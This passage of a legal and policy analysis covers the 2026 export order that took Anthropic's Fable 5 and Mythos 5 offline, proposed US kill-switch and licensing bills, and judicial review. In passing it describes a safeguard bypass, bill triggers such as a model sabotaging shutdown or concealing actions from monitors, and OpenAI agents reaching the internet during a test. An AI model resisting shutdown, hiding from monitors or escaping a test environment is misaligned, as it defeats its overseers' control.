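The order against Anthropic was more abrupt than the phenformin suspension, which gave patients 90 days to change treatment. Anthropic received a letter on a Friday evening and says it gave no specific details of the danger.

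### Two accounts of the same weakness

The government published neither the letter nor its evidence at the time. Sacks publicly gave the government's account, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), compares that account with Anthropic's. The Anthropic column below also draws on the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

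| | Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The discovery | A credible partner trusted by both sides showed a way around Fable's safeguards. | A tester found a narrow way around them, which turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. |
| Its seriousness | It could make a cyber weapon operable. | Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. |
| Before the order | The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. | The government offered only verbal evidence of the weakness. |
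| The order | It was a reluctant last resort against a company that put a consumer product ahead of safety. | It was probably a misunderstanding, and the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. |

Both sides accept that somebody got past a safeguard. Anthropic had said at the launch that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to such bypasses, and that it relied on monitoring to catch those that succeeded. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic did not address the claim that it had refused an earlier request.

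They disagree about whether Fable, with its safeguards bypassed, could do something dangerous that other public models could not. This is a technical question that a competent laboratory could have tested. If Fable could, the government had a real case for moving quickly. Otherwise, the order averted almost no risk, because an attacker only had to switch models. Kessler's testimony suggests that the procedure did not require Commerce to get an answer from other agencies first. Anthropic and the administration each had an obvious interest in their own reading.

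Some observers suspected retaliation, but alarm about hacking probably explains more of the government's action than a grudge does. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the two were still fighting over this in court. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, celebrated the export letter online, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. However, the trusted partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little reason to invent a danger, and the administration also restricted an OpenAI model two weeks later. Bad relations may well have made it harder to settle the matter by telephone.

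### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Paris sends a question to a model running on a server in Virginia, the model stays on that server. The Commerce Department therefore needed a theory of what Anthropic was exporting.

The weights are the easiest candidate, since giving them to a foreigner probably releases technology. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. A control on weights alone would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, and Rozenshtein warns that it could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the fault.

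Commerce might instead argue that some of the models' answers are exports. The export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that helps a foreign customer build such a tool could therefore be an export. This theory supports a ban on particular answers much better than a ban on two whole models. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which is the fact in dispute. The letter also named the models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

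The remaining question is whether access itself is a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely being able to access technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A customer of Fable sees answers but never the code or the weights, so using it looks much more like renting a computer than receiving a blueprint.

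Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. A customer who asks enough questions can extract some of the model's ability without seeing the weights, and Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make giving access to a model one.

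In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote also suggests that existing law may not cover such use, although legislatures sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. In 2025 the Trump administration also rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

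Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal framework plausible on its face. The later essay, written once the provisions Lutnick cited were known, calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". These arguments suggest that Commerce's authority is sound for weights, arguable for some answers and weak for ordinary use, which is what the order stopped. A customer sued on 23 June, but ECRA exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review.

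### How the order ended

Commerce eased the order in two steps. By 27 June Lutnick had allowed a limited return of Mythos because, he wrote in a letter seen by Axios, Anthropic had dealt with the risks (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, or to let its own foreign staff work with the model. For a few days, the government therefore decided which customers Anthropic could supply.

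On 30 June Lutnick wrote again, telling Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

To have the order lifted, Anthropic had to satisfy Commerce, which had not published a standard for doing so. In a letter dated 18 June and posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members were still asking what criteria had to be met for the models to return and who would decide. Commerce imposed the control, judged the repair and chose the day the control ended.

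### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but when it announced the model on 26 June, while Fable was still offline, it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. In a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch.

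Nobody has pointed to a law that OpenAI would have broken by ignoring the request, and there was no published test for the company to pass. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in comments that PYMNTS quoted from Politico. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying that officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired the experts needed to assess them.

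The framework Trump ordered in June could have supplied such a test. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported a day later that officials intended to show the details only to participating companies. There may be good reason to classify the hacking tests themselves, because publishing them would show attackers what to look for. There is less apparent reason to keep the procedure, the deadlines or the definition of a participant secret.

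Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A large laboratory that has seen the rules can plan its releases around them, while a smaller developer may not find out whether the rules apply to it until it is ready to publish.

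The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has read it, or whether a participating company may still share its model with a foreign government. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

### The September accord

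In the autumn the administration's public emphasis moved from government review to what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

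- monitoring of its models in training and in use, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to get into systems without permission;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an outside auditor who checks it independently;
- a committee of independent directors who read the audits and see that the company fixes what is wrong.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards a standard of self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI open.

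Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due at the start of February 2027. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

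On 3 December, members of the force met the signatories and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January.

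The government's civilian testing unit, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing assessments and had no permanent director in November, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Former officials said its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Without published assessments, it is harder for outsiders to check whether any future request to delay a model has a technical basis.

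### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

The documents support the administration's position. Its order disclaims mandatory licensing, its framework is called voluntary, and the accord gives it no power to block anything. Some supporters of compulsory review also accept that the system is voluntary. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory tests before release, argues that the present voluntary system can't replace them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

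Critics on both left and right argue, based on what happened to the companies, that the government has created a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argues that the June order was setting up "de facto involuntary licensing" and that the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes proved it. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do. Conner also allows that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

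The GPT-5.6 launch closely fits the definition of de facto licensing. The government asked for a delay, OpenAI waited against its own wishes, the government approved, and OpenAI launched. A request is voluntary only if a company can safely refuse it. The strongest evidence that companies could not comes from Sacks, who was defending the order against Anthropic. He said Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw its model, and the export letter followed. Other developers could infer that refusing a request might bring a similar response, whatever the executive order said about licensing.

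The evidence for a lasting licensing system is weaker. It consists of one launch that plainly waited for approval, one export order that Commerce withdrew within three weeks, and the earlier objection to wider access to Mythos Preview. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how many later models went through it, or whether any developer declined to take part and faced no consequences. "De facto licensing" accurately describes June and early July 2026. It is reasonable to suspect that the term also fits December, since Commerce can still send another letter, but the public evidence doesn't establish this.

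If the practice has continued, its informality is a problem in itself. A company waiting for a telephone call cannot read the standard it has to meet or appeal a refusal, as an applicant for a statutory licence usually can, and complaining publicly might make its next release harder. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee access to a new model before an election and withholds it from the other's. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but it would be difficult to detect under an unpublished framework.

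Anthropic's position is awkward too, because the letter came only days after Amodei's essay asking for a blocking power. In its statement, the company repeated that it supports such a power, provided a statute makes the process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Several members of Congress have proposed statutes of this kind, but none of the federal proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of the rules for frontier developers.

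## What the proposed licensing and shutdown laws would allow

Legislators, campaign groups and Anthropic have all proposed statutes that would let the US government stop a frontier model without relying on an export rule. The proposals differ most on when officials could step in. Some would have officials examine a model before its release, while others would only let an official stop it afterwards. The European Union already has such a power, and the European Commission has been able to use it against general-purpose models since August 2026.

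### Permission before release

The most demanding text is the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), which the Washington advocacy group wrote for members of Congress to adapt. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* reviews it section by section. A new agency would classify models by danger, at first largely by training compute. Below 10^24 FLOP, a developer would face no restrictions. Above that, it would have to register its training plan, test the model every month, and stop training if the model scored 80 percent on any of several benchmarks. A "high-concern" model would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights, and deployment. A panel of three randomly chosen judges would have 60 days to decide each application, and a rejected company could appeal to a board and then to court.

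The panel would score applicants partly on their reputation and resources. Mowshowitz supports permits in principle but dislikes this part, because officials could use it to turn down Elon Musk or keep newcomers out. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the whole scheme an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" (prior restraint is a government ban on expression before it is published). The Center for AI Policy put more weight on outside auditors in its 2025 version but kept the deployment permit.

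In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed a narrower bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers would run a test designed by a new Commerce Department office and send it the results. The head of the office could then conduct a review of up to 90 days and prohibit the model's release if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risks.

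This resembles drug licensing, except that S. 5616 let a developer release a model while the office was still reviewing it. The bill banned only the release of models the office had already prohibited. The sponsors may have meant to leave a waiting period to regulations, since the bill let the Commerce Secretary set timelines. A developer that was refused could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Secretary, with 90 days allowed for each. It might wait nine months for a final answer, and the bill created no appeal to a court.

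*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and data centres would need one if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need one, and would have to declare the intended purposes and sectors. The data-centre threshold is very low. A hundred chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second would reach it, and they would take more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. S. 5616 set a reporting threshold for data centres a thousand times higher. A low threshold makes it harder to split a training run among small sites, but it also covers many operators who have nothing to do with frontier models.

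ControlAI would also ban some AI systems outright, including those that surpass humans at general tasks and those that improve other AI systems. A bipartisan commission with staggered terms would run the regulator. This structure offers some protection against a president who wants to reward friends. A separate board of experts could order shutdowns. The outline specifies no time limits, appeals or penalties.

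Amodei's June proposal, with the conditions Anthropic attached, is less sweeping. It would allow a release to be reversed, which matters because S. 5616 had no way to recall a model that passed review and later proved dangerous.

### Orders without a permit system

On 23 July 2026, three days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, House members introduced two bills. The bills would let developers release models without permission but give the government a way to stop them.

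The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- it operates an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing;
- it offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar;
- it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

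The bill's revenue condition is ambiguous. If "such technology" means one particular model, the bill doesn't cover a new model in the year it launches, because that model earned nothing the year before. Under that reading, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have been exempt for all of 2026. The sponsors presumably meant all of a company's large models together, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could clarify this in the yearly update to the definitions that the bill requires. A company that publishes model weights but doesn't host any models also seems to be exempt, although a shutdown order could do little about its models anyway.

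Companies covered by H.R. 9917 would have to maintain a working way to shut down a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a supporter, compares this to brakes, which are "the reason cars go fast". This requirement is the least worrying part of the bill, because the company decides when to use these controls unless the government issues an order.

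The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a much longer bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties increase with the size of the developer. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed private auditor, which reports at least every six months. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin praises the bill's size-based tiers for sparing start-ups.

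H.R. 9925 addresses one of Ball's objections to compute thresholds by including the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run. But regulators could raise the threshold and not lower it, so they could not extend it to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute. The bill would also override state rules on the same subjects, probably including much of California's SB 53. Its sponsors want one national standard instead of many state ones.

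H.R. 9925 provides few measures between a bad audit and an emergency order. Auditors can recommend corrections, regulations might make some of them compulsory, and the Attorney General can sue to enforce the reporting and auditing duties. But the bill contains no ordinary power to suspend a model after notice and a hearing. A Commerce Secretary who wanted a model off the market would have to call the danger imminent.

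The European Commission's powers come closer to ordinary regulation. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer, test a model, and request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses such a request faces a heavy fine. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

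### What has to happen first

The proposals differ in what allows an official to act. The first row of the table shows the Center for AI Policy's proposed emergency power, which is separate from its proposed permits.

| | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model law | AI-related risk to national security | The president | A declaration of emergency | Suspend permits, seize weights, halt all frontier AI work |
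| S. 5616 | Results of a test before release | An under secretary of commerce | Risk "insufficiently mitigated" | Prohibit release |
| ControlAI | A dangerous model or application | A board of experts | None stated | Shutdown |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A failed test for one of four dangers | The government, using authorised evaluators | Technical facts | Block or reverse a release |
| H.R. 9917 | An incident that has already occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | None stated | Any proportionate action, up to shutdown |
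| H.R. 9925 | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties, or systemic risk | The European Commission | Measures must be "necessary and appropriate" | Reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

H.R. 9917 recognises four kinds of incident. The first is a model sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down. The second is a model doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The third is a model concealing a capability, intention or action from whatever monitors it. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes the pursuit of any goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

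The definition of a loss-of-control scenario sets a minimum amount of harm only for unintended killing or damage. Read literally, it covers a customer-service agent that tries to end conversations early when its operator wanted it to help people. However, the response has to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown over something so small.

In other respects the trigger is too narrow, because the Secretary has to determine that an incident "has occurred". If a public model gave anyone workable instructions for a biological weapon, it would be doing what its users asked, so on a strict reading there might be no incident until at least ten people were dead. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), published by Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, describes a government able to act on a "credible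 risk" of catastrophe. But the bill applies that phrase to the graduated controls that companies may have to maintain, not to the government's orders.

H.R. 9917 also excludes behaviour during red-teaming, which means adversarial testing in a controlled environment, or during "other structured testing". Developers have to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and they would look for it less if each discovery gave the government grounds for a shutdown. But the Hugging Face attack also began in a structured test, and Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems the attack caused. The government could argue that the red-teaming exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached the internet, because the environment was no longer controlled. That argument might succeed, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would probably win by arguing that this broader exclusion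 still covered the attack.

H.R. 9925 allows action before anyone is hurt. To act, the Commerce Secretary must find a present or impending risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger has to come from the model helping with a weapon, engaging in serious misconduct without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Because the power covers development and internal use, officials could have used it on OpenAI's agents during their test if they had thought the threatened damage was large enough.

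H.R. 9925 is less clear about how likely the catastrophe must be, since it requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but gives no probability. In the phenformin case, the court interpreted a similar phrase, "imminent hazard", by asking whether serious harm was likely before the ordinary procedure could be completed. The bill has no ordinary procedure for suspending a model, so a court could not use the same test.

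The Commerce Secretary must also back the finding with a technical assessment, but only if the department has published methods for making one. The Secretary can therefore avoid this duty by not publishing any. Because frameworks went unpublished over the summer, Congress should require the department to publish its methods.

### How long an order lasts

H.R. 9917 sets no end date for orders, no renewal procedure and no duty to lift an order after the company fixes the fault. It also doesn't specify how long a company must keep a model off after shutting it down. The company could argue that it has complied once it confirms the shutdown, or that an order is no longer proportionate once the danger has passed. But fines of up to $20 million a day would probably deter it from testing either argument by switching the model back on.

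Orders under H.R. 9925 expire unless the government acts again. A provisional order, which the Commerce Secretary can issue before making the full finding, lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time. Each order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them. However, the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, and Congress doesn't vote on them.

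The Center for AI Policy proposed much wider powers but limited how long they could last. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. A critic had put the initial period at six months. In his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, replied that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, which he called a reasonable precaution.

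Mowshowitz dislikes states of emergency but defended the Center's version. He asked whether a president who believes that a model threatens imminent catastrophe should wait for Congress to pass a law. He expected that a government without an emergency power would act anyway and call it something else. Two years later the Commerce Department did so, calling its action an export control. This is a good argument for having a statute, but it doesn't show why the statute should allow a general moratorium or the seizure of weights.

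| | Time limit | Review | Publicity | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model law | One year, then Congress decides | For permits, an appeal board and then the courts | Yearly statistics to Congress | 10 to 25 years in prison for defying an emergency order |
| S. 5616 | None | A second review, then appeal to the Commerce Secretary | Yearly statistics to Congress | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |
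| H.R. 9917 | None | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court in Washington | Report to Congress; notice to users | Up to $20 million a day |
| H.R. 9925 | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing; federal trial court in Washington for final orders | Congress told within 3 days; final orders published | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |
| EU AI Act | None fixed | Chance to respond; EU courts | Trade secrets stay confidential | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

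The maximum European fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million. The maximum fine under H.R. 9917 would exceed that after 30 days of noncompliance.

Prison terms are a stronger deterrent for individual managers, but they can also give a cynical developer a reason not to apply for a permit. Mowshowitz noticed that the Center's model law made it a misdemeanour to use a frontier model without ever applying for a permit, but a felony to train one after being refused.

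### Who checks the decision

Under H.R. 9917, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order. The Secretary, who made the original decision, then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force in the meantime. The bill gives the company no right to see the evidence, so it may have to write its petition without it. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

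The Secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the government to publish anything. The public would probably still hear of a shutdown, because the company must tell users about the order as far as it can.

H.R. 9925 gives the company a better hearing. The company has ten days to apply for one, and the Commerce Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the application. The government must give the company access to all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary still makes the final decision, and no court may intervene against a provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the company claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model offline for six weeks without a judge examining the evidence.

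The best reason for that restriction is that a government facing a real emergency needs time to act before litigation begins. But H.R. 9925 already prevents a company's lawsuit from automatically pausing a final order. Applying the same rule to the first 45 days would have protected the government while letting a judge intervene in a plainly baseless case.

### The June order under H.R. 9917

Suppose H.R. 9917 had been law on Friday 12 June, and the administration had used it against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 instead of sending an export letter. Suppose also that the revenue test counted all of Anthropic's large models together.

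The order would probably not have met the bill's trigger conditions. Sacks and Anthropic both described a demonstrated way around Fable's safeguards, not a model resisting shutdown, hiding what it was doing or causing mass harm. The government might have argued that a model which escapes its safety restrictions is out of control, but here a person got around them. If the discovery came from structured testing, the bill excluded it anyway. So even if Sacks was right about how dangerous the weakness was, the bill would not clearly have allowed the order. Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to models with "insufficient guardrails", but the text does not list insufficient guardrails as a trigger.

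The Secretary of Homeland Security, not Lutnick, would have had to sign the order, after consulting Lutnick and the Director of National Intelligence. This would have blocked the procedure Commerce followed, since Kessler told the House that the decision had no interagency review. The requirement isn't very demanding, though, because the Secretary doesn't need the other two officials to agree.

If the government had got past both obstacles, H.R. 9917 would have permitted most of what Anthropic complained about. The government could have issued the order without warning on a Friday evening, put it into effect at once and given no details of the danger. The Secretary could have directly ordered the worldwide shutdown that Lutnick's letter caused only indirectly. But a ban that applied only to foreigners would have been harder to defend as proportionate to a software weakness, and the threat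 of criminal charges would have had no basis in the bill, which relies on fines.

Under H.R. 9917, Anthropic would have had until 5:21 p.m. on Sunday to ask for reconsideration. If it had asked at the deadline, the answer would have been due by 19 June. It could have gone to the appeals court at any point until 11 August. Commerce actually lifted the order on 30 June, but the bill would not have required anyone to do so.

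Under the bill, Anthropic would have notified users, and Congress would have received the government's determination and a list of the actions it had ordered. The order itself could have stayed secret. The four House members who wrote on 18 June would have learned why the government had acted. They would not have learned what Anthropic had to do to get its models back, which was their main question, because the bill requires no such criteria.

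H.R. 9917 would not have stopped Lutnick from sending his letter, because it would add a new power and leave the old ones in place. An official who found the conditions for using the new power too demanding could use export law instead.

H.R. 9925 is meant to close that route. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill, and a developer could sue over an order made any other way. But this limit applies only to orders made for that reason. Lutnick cited military intelligence and emerging technology, and a future Secretary could do the same without using the word "catastrophic". A court would then have to decide what the real reason was.

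The June order also shows the weakness of H.R. 9925's provisional stage. The order lasted 18 days, well short of 45, so it could have begun and ended within that stage, without publication or ordinary court review. Anthropic would still have been better off under the bill. The order would have had to state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have had a copy by 15 June. The administration would have had to offer Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, or explain in writing why there was no time. That requirement would have made little difference if Sacks is right that the company refused a request to fix the problem.

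### Where the proposals stand

S. 5616 lapsed when its Congress ended in January 2025, two weeks after Romney introduced it, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct. The official record shows that H.R. 9917 was introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the same day. Tam's survey found that no federal proposal had become law by late November. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

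## What courts can stop, and what they leave alone

In 2026, American courts struck down a president's emergency tariffs and disagreed about whether the Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic, but they never ruled on the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. A company that wants a court to stop an order has to be allowed to sue, and it has to show that officials used a power Congress never gave them or violated a constitutional right. It also needs a ruling before the order has done its damage.

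### Who can sue

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that is unlawful or badly reasoned. They can't challenge most export orders this way, because Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's notice, hearing and judicial review provisions.

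The exemption long predates AI. According to the National Academies, the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export-control law with one. The reason for it is that export decisions often depend on intelligence and diplomacy, which judges are poorly placed to second-guess. That reason is less convincing when an order also cuts off Americans' access to a product.

A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that an order violates the Constitution, because courts do not read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress says so clearly. It can also argue that the order was ultra vires, meaning outside the agency's legal powers. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered such a claim in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), after the Commerce Department put a textile company on a trade blacklist over forced labour. The court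 required the company to show an agency error so extreme that it came close to a lack of jurisdiction, and the company lost.

That test would make it hard for a challenger to overturn Commerce's position on whether using a hosted model is an export. In an ordinary APA case, judges decide for themselves what a statute means. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), but it based that rule on the judicial-review part of the APA, which doesn't apply to ECRA. A court could therefore leave a mistaken reading of "export" in place if the error wasn't serious enough to fail the test.

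ECRA does keep a hearing for a company that faces a civil penalty, but a developer would have to defy an order to get that hearing. Few companies would do that after a letter that threatened criminal charges.

The suit against the June order never got far enough to test any of this. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to set the order aside, planned to seek an injunction, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

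According to the Harvard Law Review essay, one of Legion's arguments was that the models and their answers are "informational materials". This argument had an obvious problem, because Congress protected such materials in IEEPA, and Commerce had relied on a different statute, ECRA.

Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. In *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by her firm, Spencer Fane, one of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, says the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court has decided that question. Courts normally hear only live disputes. They make an exception for short-lived government actions that are likely to recur against the same party, but a plaintiff has to continue its case to use it.

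Anthropic was not a party to Legion's suit. When asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. Anthropic was willing to sue the government and was already suing the Pentagon. But it needed Commerce's approval to get its models back, and a developer in that position has good reason to negotiate instead.

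### Whether Congress granted the power

The leading case on emergency action without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. Courts now mostly follow the concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, lowest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants, and uncertain when Congress has left the matter open. Truman's power was at its lowest, because Congress had considered allowing such seizures in 1947 and decided against it.

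An AI order under export law is easier to defend because Commerce can point to a statute. The dispute is over how much the statute covers, and a challenger might invoke the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, officials need clear authorisation from Congress, rather than vague or general wording, to claim power over a matter of great economic or political importance.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the emergency statute IEEPA does not authorise a president to impose tariffs in peacetime (Arnold & Porter, *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open*, 2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate … importation" in an emergency. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor,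 Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson were in the majority, and Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented (SCOTUSblog, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*).

All six justices in the majority agreed that the text did not allow tariffs. But only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). In those parts, Roberts wrote that a president who claims such a broad power "must identify clear congressional authorization", as Lawfare reports. He added that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes or foreign affairs, in a passage quoted by Reason (2026). SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) says he also suggested that courts should be sceptical when a president uses an alleged emergency to take over a power that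 belongs to Congress.

Only three justices signed those passages, so they don't bind lower courts. The holding does, and it shows that a general verb in an emergency statute doesn't necessarily grant a power that Congress never mentioned.

The ruling threatens broad AI schemes more than single orders. A president who declared an AI emergency and used IEEPA to require a licence for every frontier model would be claiming control of a whole industry under a 1977 statute that doesn't mention AI. Mark and Scher, who think approval before release is sound policy, expect the major questions doctrine to require a new law from Congress for it.

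The June order was harder to challenge in court because it covered two products from one company, and ECRA expressly allows interim controls on emerging technologies. ECRA also has an exemption from judicial review that IEEPA lacks, so a president who declares a national emergency may face fuller review in court than a Commerce official who sends a letter without declaring one.

### Whether weights and answers are speech

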